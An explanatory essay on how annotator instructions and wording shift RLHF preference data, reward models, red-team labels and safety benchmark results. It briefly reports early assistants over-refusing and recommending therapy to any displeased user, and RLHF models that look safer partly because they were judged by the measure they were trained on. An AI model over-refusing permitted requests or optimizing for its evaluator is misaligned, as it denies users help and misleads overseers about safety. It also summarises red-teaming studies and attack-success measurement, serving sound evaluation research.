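Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the scores:

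P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The
 predicted chance that a person chooses response A over response B is the logistic function of r_A − r_B, where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if A's score is higher by 3, it is 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible under this formula.

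Suppose a content warning makes every response seem worse by *c*. The difference becomes (r_A − c) − (r_B − c), which is still r_A − r_B, so the warning doesn't affect the choices. In the threshold model, the same warning would raise the share of items labeled harmful.

A cue can instead change how much harm counts against other qualities. Suppose a response's score is its helpfulness minus its harm multiplied by a weight, *w*:

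r = helpfulness − w × harm

Response A is detailed but somewhat risky, with a helpfulness of 3 and a harm of 1. Response B is more cautious, with a helpfulness of 2 and a harm of 0.2. The table shows how different cues affect the choice between them.

| Effect of the cue | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue (w = 1) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 55% |
| Both scores fall by 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 55% |
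| Both scores are halved | 1.0 | 0.9 | 52% |
| Weight on harm doubles (w = 2) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 35% |

Halving both scores might represent hurried annotators who distinguish less between responses. They choose A less often, but still more than half the time. Doubling the weight on harm reverses the preference, even though the annotators perceive the same help and harm in each response as before. If *w* is the weight on harm, A's score minus B's is 1 − 0.8*w*, so B scores higher once *w* exceeds 1.25.

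The reversal happens because A is better on one quality and worse on the other. If A instead scored 3 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harm, and B scored 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harm, A would be better on both, and doubling the weight on harm would only raise the chance of choosing A from 86% to 93%. The effect of a cue on a preference dataset therefore depends on how many of its pairs involve a trade-off, as pairs that test how a model handles risky requests often do.

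Whether a framing effect cancels also depends on how people choose between the responses. Some may first rule out any response that seems harmful, and compare helpfulness only if both pass. If their threshold for harm drops from 1.1 to 0.9, A no longer passes and they choose B. An instruction such as "choose the more helpful response unless it is harmful" encourages this approach, and so makes the choice depend on the threshold again. The effect of a warning about one topic also won't cancel if only one of the responses touches on that topic.

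Separate ratings can lose information that direct comparisons keep. Lambert describes building pairs from such ratings by matching the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If a cue raises all harm ratings by two points on a ten-point scale, responses that would have scored 8 and 9 both score 10.

### Instructions that set the weight

Developers have deliberately changed the weight given to harm through their instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early preference data in two separate tasks. In one, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more *harmful* response. Workers weren't asked to weigh help against harm in either task, so the balance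 between the two depended on how the researchers later combined the data.

Many of Bai and colleagues' early trained models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. They also found that, beyond the first turn of a conversation, their models had never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like. This would make sense if workers kept steering conversations towards the worse response.

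When Ouyang and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, they told the labelers who produced training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If the two instructions corresponded to weights of 1 and 2, the training labelers would choose response A 55% of the time and the evaluators would choose it 35% of the time. A reward model that had learned the training preferences perfectly would then seem to make mistakes in the evaluation. This would be a definition effect, because the two groups had different instructions about what "better" meant.

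Some newer projects score helpfulness and safety separately. The guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle both images and text, tell annotators to ignore safety and moral responsibility when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3. A response that lacks depth gets 0 whether or not it raises safety concerns, so a bare refusal will normally get 0. Separate scores let developers choose the weight on harm after annotation and change it without annotating again. The instructions still influence the scores, since annotators given a different definition of helpfulness might well give credit for a refusal that points someone to a doctor.

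Current commercial practice is harder to describe, but according to Lambert, the buyer and the data vendor agree on detailed instructions covering edge cases and priorities. The data arrives in weekly batches, often over about six weeks, and the first weeks are partly for calibration. If the priorities change between batches, the combined data mixes different weights. Suppose half the choices between A and B come from annotators with a weight of 1 and half from annotators with a weight of 2. Overall, 45% choose A, and the reward model learns roughly the scores it would have learned from a single group with a weight of 1.5, which matches neither set of instructions.

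Outsiders can rarely check preference data for these effects. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, and concluded that current disclosure about RLHF is not enough for meaningful evaluation that takes different people's values into account.

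A project can estimate the weights better from its annotators' choices than by asking them what matters to them. Someone who ranks safety first on a form may not choose the safer response more often. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people stated in a survey with the features they rewarded when judging AI responses. It found no detectable relationship between people's relative priorities and the weight they gave to length, refusal language, or lists and headings. Concrete comments were more informative, because requests for shorter or longer responses did track the weight people gave to length, a feature the survey hadn't mentioned. Failing to detect a relationship doesn't prove there is none, and the study compared people with different priorities, not people with different instructions.

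### "Which is better?" and "which is worse?"

The Bradley–Terry model treats picking the better response and picking the worse one as equivalent. If 55% of annotators call A better, 45% should call it worse. Psychologists have questioned whether people's choices work this way. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, give an example based on work by the psychologist Eldar Shafir. One vacation has beautiful nature and is a dream destination, but it is expensive and far away. The other is a local getaway with few strong advantages or disadvantages. People tend to pick the dream destination both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

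The proposed explanation is that people look for reasons to choose when asked to choose, and for reasons to reject when asked to reject. For harm ratings, "which is better?" might then draw attention to helpfulness, and "which is worse?" to harm. If annotators gave harm a weight of 1 under the first wording and 2 under the second, 55% would call response A the better one and 65% would call it the worse one, for a total of 120% instead of 100%. A simple test is to ask separate groups the two questions about the same pairs. A total well above 100% for the riskier responses would mean that the wording had changed the weights.

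The human evidence for this effect is mixed. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, repeated one of Shafir's choose-or-reject problems and didn't find the predicted pattern. An annotation project shouldn't assume either that the two questions give different results or that they are interchangeable.

Christian and colleagues looked for a similar asymmetry in ten publicly available reward models. They had each model score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model. The researchers then compared the scores with a standard list that rates the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5.

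Positive words got higher scores, as they should, but in eight of the ten models, scores also changed more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative ones. Nine models showed this pattern when the question was about the "best" thing. When it was about the "worst" thing, negative words scored higher on average, and five of the ten models were more sensitive to differences among negative words. The "worst" scores were not simply the "best" scores reversed, since many tokens scored low on both questions and a few, such as "depends", scored high on both.

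Christian and colleagues suggest that the usual practice of asking people for the better response may leave reward models less sensitive at the negative end, where sensitivity matters for safety training. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it varied the question given to the reward model, not the question given to human annotators. "Best" and "worst" also have different correct answers, so a reward model should score "despair" higher when the question asks for the worst. To test the effect on training, researchers would have to train one reward model on answers to "which is better?" and another on answers to "which is worse?", using the same pairs of responses.

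The ten models agreed more closely with a public ranking of things and ideas on its top 100 items (rank correlation 0.19) than on its bottom 100 (0.08). This comparison with people is suggestive, but the website behind the ranking also asks a positively worded question, "Which do you rank higher?", so the human ranking could be less reliable at the bottom too. Positive wording isn't universal, since Bai and colleagues' harmlessness task asked for the more harmful response.

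### Teaching people to fit the model

If annotators don't choose in the way a reward model assumes, developers can change the model or try to change how the annotators choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests the second approach. Its experiments use a driving game rather than harm judgments. Unlike in harm studies, the researchers knew what participants were supposed to value, because they taught everyone the scoring rules before collecting any preferences.

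In the game, a vehicle loses a point for most moves, gains a point for each coin it collects, and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants saw two short stretches of driving and chose one. Two reasonable rules can lead to different choices. Scoring each stretch by the points earned within it favors a vehicle that stops for a coin, while scoring it by how far the driving departed from the best available decisions favors a vehicle that heads for the destination. Both rules apply the logistic function to their scores.

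Showing participants one of these quantities next to each path moved their choices towards the corresponding rule, even though nobody told them to use it (about 40 people per condition). Training people to calculate the quantity also worked for both rules, with ten people per condition. When people learned a rule in one game and then made choices in another, the points rule carried over but the decision rule didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation tired people out. The untrained group was also already following the decision rule fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

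The experiment most relevant to annotation changed only the question. One group read "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The "immediate outcomes" wording had a small but statistically significant effect in the intended direction, while the "decision-making" wording had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, neither new wording significantly moved choices towards its own target, but a wording meant to encourage a third rule moved them towards the decision-making rule instead. The wording of such questions can evidently affect choices in ways that their writers cannot predict.

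These wording results come from very few people. In the first question experiment, each of the three groups had nine participants, who made about 50 choices apiece. The significance test, like Li, Papay and Klinger's, treated those choices as independent. The researchers also removed 33 of 60 people for failing comprehension or attention checks, so the results may not hold for less careful annotators.

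People trained in the points rule followed it more closely than untrained people, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical limit on what can be learned about the underlying rewards from choices that follow that rule. When annotators fit a model's assumptions, their data may be easier to predict but no more useful.

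In harm annotation, the two rules might correspond to rating a response by its likely consequences or by the judgment it shows. Suppose a chatbot gives a medicine dose without asking the user's age, and the dose happens to be safe. An annotator who reads "which response has the better outcome?" may not object, but one who reads "which response shows better judgment?" probably will. Because nobody has taught these annotators a correct scoring rule, a difference in their choices wouldn't show which question better reflected what they value.

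### The same request in other words

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many answers in preference data don't reflect genuine preferences. They reanalyzed the PRISM dataset, in which people scored how much they liked chatbot responses, and the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they could think of no real preference that would explain the scores, and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the dataset. Comparison with other replies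 may also explain the scores for the reply to "Hello", since PRISM participants often saw several models' replies together and could rate the same reply higher beside a poor one than beside a good one.

The main evidence about wording comes from PluriHarms, which used a language model to measure how similar its prompts were and found seven similar pairs that the same people had rated. The paper classifies three of these pairs as equivalent requests in different words. Across these three pairs, 16.7% of the comparisons showed a rating difference of more than 30 points.

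| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor prompts had clearly different averages. For the app, more than a fifth of people's scores shifted by over 30 points, but they shifted in both directions, so the average barely changed. The wording may have affected people differently, or many people might have scored the same prompt differently on a second reading. PluriHarms can't distinguish these explanations because nobody rated an identical prompt twice. Some of the 16.7% is probably ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of wording.

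It is also debatable whether the pairs are equivalent. One Goldman Sachs prompt is about the degrees that executives commonly hold, and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. These are different questions, though equally harmless. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximizing power output, which could sound more like an engineering goal. The similarity measure can't establish equivalence, because it also matched a prompt about gaining the trust of children under 12 with one about teenagers, which the researchers treated as different requests. A single researcher judged whether the pairs were equivalent.

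The overall share of large differences, 16.7%, depends heavily on which pairs are in the dataset because there are only three. Almost everyone rated the Goldman Sachs prompts near zero, which left little room for disagreement. Without that pair, the share rises to about 23%. Three pairs are enough to show that large differences occur, but too few to estimate how common such differences are in preference data generally.

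Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded PluriHarms prompts. Only one pair produced a statistically significant shift. The reported average shift was 17.7 points, yet only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on either pair. These two figures are hard to reconcile unless nearly everyone else moved by just under 15 points in the same direction. The survey therefore adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

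### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, but the details in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. They split the annotators at the median inconsistency, repeatedly drew groups of five, and counted a score above the midpoint as harmful. Compared with groups drawn from all annotators, groups of the more consistent annotators gave a different majority label for 17 prompts, and groups of the less consistent annotators did so for 11.

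Filtering out the less consistent half of the annotators changed the labels on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. The published figure appears to add the 11 prompts from the opposite exercise, which brings the total to 28, or just under 19%. Removing half of the annotators at random would also change some labels, particularly on prompts that divide people almost evenly, but the appendix doesn't include that comparison.

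The measure of inconsistency is a larger problem. For each annotator, it divides the variance of their scores for different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of their own scores. A low ratio counts as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. The measure doesn't compare two ratings of the same prompt.

Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity. A strict annotator scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, a variance of 20. A more discriminating annotator scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a variance of 1,000. If random selections of each person's scores have a variance of about 1,000, the strict annotator's ratio is 0.02 and the discriminating annotator's is 1. By this measure, the discriminating annotator has no clear preferences, even though their scores rise steadily with severity.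 The strict annotator looks consistent because their scores are at or near the top of the scale and have little room to vary.

This could help explain the paper's finding that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be lenient. But if strict annotators' ratings are already near the top of the scale, they have little room to vary, so these annotators will look more consistent even when their judgments are no more stable than anyone else's. A project that filtered annotators by this measure might remove those who are lenient and those who distinguish between degrees of harm, see more items labelled harmful, and believe that its labels had improved.

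Repeating some prompts would give a better measure. Researchers could then compare strict and lenient annotators on prompts that both groups rated near the middle of the scale, where ratings can move up or down. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, at least 20 items apart. They acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether filtering by their measure improves a reward model.

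### Are these answers preferences?

Even if the published percentages are uncertain, some annotators clearly give different answers to very similar questions. One response is that reward models already allow for this. If someone would choose A over B in 75% of situations, the Bradley–Terry model represents that as a score difference of about 1.1, which is a weak but real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences. They object to applying it to answers from people who have no preference, or to answers that vary with surface wording, because a reward model shouldn't learn either.

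Developers could add terms to the model for each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. These terms help when annotators differ from one another, but they can't remove a wording effect that all annotators share. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that ordinary noise models can't handle errors biased towards leniency, but that argument depends on a doubtful measure of inconsistency.

Carelessness could also explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the type of content, which makes carelessness less likely to be the whole explanation. However, people who pass an attention check can still give little thought to a chatbot's greeting after rating dozens of others, so carelessness probably accounts for some of the inconsistency.

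Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks instead whether annotators need preferences of their own. He distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

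When an annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgment, an answer is correct if it matches the one the designers would have given, which the designers can check against their own labels. The annotator doesn't need a prior opinion about the response. If the annotator's answer changes with the wording, at least one of the two answers is a mistake.

If a project uses annotators to measure community opinion, unstable answers are a finding about the community. People who call a prompt about a reactor harmful under one wording and acceptable under another may have no single opinion to measure. The project can still report how they respond to several reasonable wordings, but it shouldn't present the result from one wording as public opinion.

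People can legitimately make up their minds while they deliberate, which is a good answer to the claim that only pre-existing preferences deserve weight. A jury's verdict counts even though the jurors don't arrive with a settled preference about it. But if a small change in wording can reverse annotators' decisions, whoever writes the question holds some of the authority that supposedly belongs to the annotators. Coyne also thinks annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers consent to it. Lambert says professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and developers don't usually choose these workforces to represent the public.

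The wording of a question can suggest one of these roles even if no one intended it. "Which best fits company policy?" prompts annotators to think like the designers, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" prompts them to report on others. Asking whether the system should be able to produce a response invites them to decide, and tells them how the project will use their answer. Knowing this may itself affect what they choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people changed their choices when they believed the choices would train an AI. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow. An annotator who privately finds a crude joke harmless might still reject it for a chatbot that children use, and a reward model trained on that choice would learn what the annotator wants from a chatbot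 rather than how harmful they find the joke.

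## Effects on red-team labels and safety benchmarks

When people compare two responses, the effect of a cue that makes both seem worse can cancel out. Red-team labels and most safety benchmarks record whether a response is harmful, or how harmful it is, so a shift in annotators' threshold changes the results directly. Red-team annotators also know which harms the project is meant to find and that someone was trying to make the model misbehave, which other annotators may not know.

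### Telling attackers what to look for

Two projects from 2022 published their instructions in enough detail to examine. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the projects show how instructions can affect both how people search for harm and how they label it.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 American crowdworkers to talk to Anthropic's AI assistants and get the assistants to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers gave the workers a short list of example topics but didn't define "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective. After each turn, workers picked the more harmful of two replies, as in Bai and colleagues' harmlessness task. At the end, workers rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad.

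Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for harmful computer code among the workers' 38,961 attacks, although the models had been trained on code. They acknowledge that they could have mentioned such attacks in the instructions, but chose not to because they wanted to encourage creativity. They also suspect that workers with more technical expertise would have tried some. The study had no comparison group with different instructions, so it can't show how much the wording contributed. A safety classifier trained on these conversations would have no examples of requests for harmful code to learn from.

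About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. If a few of them had unusually low or high thresholds for judging harm, their ratings would affect much of the dataset.

### Rating one's own attack

Attackers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful. They may have overrated their success because they had put in the effort, or underrated it because they had hoped for a more harmful response. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale to check how far other people agreed.

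Fleiss' kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted only a 3 or 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If everyone called roughly the same share of attacks successful, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.43 between an attacker and a reviewer, compared with 0.55 between two reviewers. Attackers therefore seem to have judged their attempts somewhat differently than reviewers did. Kappa doesn't show whether attackers were stricter or more lenient, so these figures can't be used to estimate a shift in their threshold for success.

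The reviewers also knew that the conversations were attacks, because they were asked how well the attacker had done. This could make an ambiguous reply look more sinister. It could also make a harmful reply look like a failed attack if the attacker had clearly wanted something worse. To separate these effects, another group would have to judge the same replies presented as part of ordinary conversations.

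The choice of measure affected one of the study's main conclusions. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear relationship between a model's size and how easy it was to attack. But scores from a separate harmlessness model indicated that larger assistants trained with RLHF were harder to attack than smaller ones. That scoring model had been trained on attackers' choices between replies, and the RLHF assistants had been trained to get high scores from it, so some of their apparent improvement came from being evaluated with the same measure they were trained on.

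### One rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave attackers a much narrower task. Each participant saw one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tried to make Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, break it. The same participant then rated whether Sparrow had broken it, on a scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

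The rule made the question more precise, but the task page also contained a strong demand characteristic. Participants read that the researchers were concerned about Sparrow breaking rules and that Sparrow sometimes broke this one. Someone who has read this and spent several minutes trying to cause a violation may well judge a borderline reply to be one.

Glaese and colleagues compared 538 conversations in which participants attacked a specific rule with 540 in which they attacked a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then checked every conversation against every rule. Participants with a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it than participants with the general rule, even though the instructions for the general rule listed all the specific ones. The difference was especially large for financial advice. Attackers didn't judge their own attempts, so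 they can't have produced this result by rating themselves generously. But the description of the experiment doesn't mention random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Narrow instructions can also miss harms. At least 19 conversations about the general rule revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 when raters judged the same conversations against the general rule. It was 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific rules into a single label for whether any had been broken. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that detailed guidelines increase agreement. But the combined label draws on many more questions than the general one, which gives raters more chances to notice a problem, so the difference in agreement may not be due to the wording alone.

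The choice of rules also affects the overall violation rate. In the data that Glaese and colleagues used to train their rule classifier, raters found a violation in 41% of ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, but in only 8% for the rule against legal advice. A test with equal numbers of attacks on each rule would have a violation rate of about 25%. With nine attacks on the legal advice rule for every attack on the other, the rate would be about 11%, without any change in the chatbot or in how people applied the rules.

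### Red-team labels in 2026

Some newer projects separate attacking from judging. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators didn't know which model had produced a response and didn't rate responses to their own prompts. Each response got about 16 ratings in the first phase and 12 in the second. The five-point scale defined each level by the consequences of the response. For example, "very harmful" meant significant harm with long-lasting consequences. Under that definition, annotators might score a crude ethnic joke lower than if they were asked how offensive it was.

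Annotators for *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* knew before they started that their labels would go into a benchmark of attacks on AI models. They were told to score the response, not the request, by whether it would materially help someone do harm. This keeps an alarming request from making a refusal look harmful. It could also lead annotators to mark an insulting response as safe because it doesn't help anyone do harm.

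Outsiders can't always find out what annotators were told. The human labels in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) follow detailed internal guidelines that the researchers can't share because of compliance rules. These guidelines go beyond the public definitions for Azure Content Safety, a Microsoft moderation service. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, reports that two annotators labeled each of 525 responses as harmful or safe without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers won't release the labels because they want to protect the annotators' privacy, so others can't test how combining the labels differently would change the results.

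*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Another 18 left the definition to the model that judged the responses. Only 13 of the 76 papers used any human annotation.

### How benchmarks ask about harm

Benchmarks also differ in what they ask people to judge. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by a demographically diverse group. The DICES-990 version has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, according to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had people rate requests to an AI assistant. Wan and colleagues published human labels for 1,040 responses to AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

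| | DICES-990 | PluriHarms | AdvBench responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Last chatbot reply in a conversation | Request, assuming the AI answers helpfully | Response to a harmful request |
| Question | Is it unsafe for any reason? | How harmful is it? | Did the attack succeed under a written criterion? |
| Scale | Yes, no, unsure | 0 to 100 | Yes, no |
| Ratings per item | About 72 on average | 100 | 1 |
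| Result | Spread of answers, overall or by group | Individual scores and their mean | One person's answer |

The DICES question lists violence, unsafe advice, stereotypes, conspiracy theories and several other problems before asking whether the reply is unsafe for "any" reason. The list clarifies that "unsafe" has a broad meaning, which is a definition effect. It may also prime raters to look for dangers they wouldn't otherwise have considered. The question doesn't specify whom the reply might endanger, although Wang and colleagues found that people give higher ratings for harm to others than for harm to themselves.

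PluriHarms anchors its harm scale with two examples, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about how to traffic children across borders at 100. A rater might score a request for help with insurance fraud at 50, but at 90 if the upper example were about shoplifting. Raters also answered 60 questions about their morals, values, empathy and knowledge of AI shortly before they rated the requests. The failed replications of subtle priming suggest that the questions had little effect on the ratings, but the data can't confirm this because every rater answered them first.

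For PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues aimed for 84% of requests to be between levels 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes PluriHarms useful for studying disagreement, but it also makes the share of requests labeled harmful very sensitive to raters' thresholds. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters, they found that the choice of raters matters too.

In Wan and colleagues' paper, the first author alone labeled the AdvBench responses, using a criterion that varied with the request. For weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if it gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news, it had to have a plausible harmful consequence. Having a written criterion is an advantage, but with only one annotator, readers can't tell how other people would apply it.

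One response in that study shows how these differences could matter. A model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The attack presumably failed under Wan and colleagues' criterion, because nobody is likely to act on the story. A DICES rater could reasonably call the story unsafe because it makes false claims. PluriHarms raters would have judged the request without seeing the story.

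### When the ranking reverses

Suppose two AI systems each answer the same 200 requests. System A gives 30 mildly harmful answers and 5 severely harmful ones. System B gives 5 mildly harmful answers and 15 severely harmful ones.

| What counts as harmful | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm only | 2.5% | 7.5% | A |
| Any harm | 17.5% | 10.0% | B |

Both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, so a reader couldn't tell from the error bars that the ranking depends on the definition. Using the broader definition is equivalent to lowering the threshold by 1.03 for system A but only 0.16 for system B, because A has many more answers that are harmful only under the broader definition.

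Annotators' instructions can reverse the ranking without completely changing the definition. Suppose annotators flag every severe answer and a share *q* of mild ones. They will flag 5 + 30*q* of A's answers and 15 + 5*q* of B's, so A looks worse once *q* exceeds 40%. A cue that raised *q* from 35% to 45% would therefore reverse the ranking. That is a threshold shift of 0.26 on the mild answers, about the size of the effect that Sap and colleagues found when they told annotators about an author's dialect. However, the two systems' rates would be nearly equal at both values of *q*, so a careful researcher wouldn't call either one safer.

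A scoring system that gives more weight to severe answers has to specify how much more. If a severe answer counts as *w* mild ones, A scores 30 + 5*w* and B scores 5 + 15*w*. A is worse when *w* is below 2.5, and B is worse when it is above. People can reasonably disagree about that weight, but they can at least see it, which they can't do with a single yes-or-no label.

### Which conclusions survive a shift

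When the threshold for harm shifts equally for two systems, their ranking stays the same if one gives more harmful answers than the other at every plausible threshold. If system B had given 40 mild and 15 severe answers, it would have looked worse than A under either definition. Rankings based on very large differences also usually stay the same. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to the same responses, and all eight ranked one attack method far above another, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

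Absolute rates are much less stable. Suppose a system passes if it gives harmful answers to at most 5% of requests, and annotators find a rate of 4%. If they lowered their threshold for harm by 0.2, the rate would rise to 6% and the system would fail. The rule for counting answers can matter even more. Wan and colleagues had an AI judge score responses from 1 to 5. The share counted as successful attacks was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% when only the maximum score counted. That difference is equivalent to a threshold shift of 0.54, although the judge's scores did not change.

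Attack success rates also depend on which requests a benchmark treats as harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy to answer, seven were borderline to answer and two were clearly acceptable to answer. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% in that category.

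All these problems can arise when comparing rates from different benchmarks. A system with a 3% rate on one benchmark isn't necessarily safer than one with a 6% rate on another, because the requests, definitions and counting rules may all differ.

Even a comparison within one benchmark can fail if the instrument affects each system differently. Wan and colleagues compared two older Meta models under the same attack. In the table, a positive shift means an evaluator had a lower threshold for harm than the human annotator.

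| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Shift | Llama-3 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | – | 5.0% | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 0.02 | 1.9% | −0.43 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | −0.08 | 7.7% | 0.22 |

Human labels showed little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3, but the HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer and OpenAI Moderation made it look more dangerous. The difference found with HarmBench was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. These mistakes depend on content, so adjusting a classifier's cutoff wouldn't remove them. Human raters could make similar mistakes if, for example, a warning about weapons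 made them suspicious of any response that mentioned a bomb.

Chouldechova and colleagues express the problem as a formula:

expected attack success rate = hit rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

In their example, half of each system's responses are truly harmful, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the measured harm rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second if the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second's. By the signal detection formulas, the judge's threshold is 0.47 lower for the second system, while d′ is nearly the same (1.8 against 1.7). The comparison can therefore be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

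When an attack counts as successful if any one of many responses is judged harmful, a small shift in the judge's threshold can greatly change the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one method had 392 chances per request and the other had one. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 32% of requests will seem to succeed even if all 392 responses are harmless. Lowering the judge's threshold by 0.21 standard deviations doubles the error rate to 0.2% and raises that share to 54%. Real errors tend to repeat on similar responses, so the actual increase would probably be smaller.

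Comparisons between successive versions of a model might understate improvements in safety if annotators rate each version in a separate batch. If each version is safer than the last, harmful responses become rarer from one batch to the next, and annotators might widen their idea of harm, as Levari and colleagues' participants did. Mixing responses from old and new versions in the same batch, without telling annotators which is which, would avoid this.

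The size of these effects on real red-team labels must mostly be inferred, because there seem to be no randomized tests of wording on human red-team or benchmark labels. Wan and colleagues showed that evaluators and cutoffs change measured success rates, but their evaluators were automated. The nearest evidence comes from social media posts, where Kern and colleagues found shifts of up to 0.19 from layout alone.

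### From human labels to an automated judge

Researchers often check an AI judge by measuring how well it agrees with human labels. If the annotators' instructions affected those labels, they can also affect the judge's decisions. Suppose a judge ranks 1,000 responses by severity exactly as people do. With neutral instructions, annotators call 100 of them harmful. With more alarming instructions, they use a lower threshold and call 160 harmful. If the developers choose the judge's cutoff to match the labels, the judge will agree perfectly with the annotators in both cases. But when it later grades 100,000 similar responses, it will flag 10,000 with the first cutoff and 16,000 with the second.

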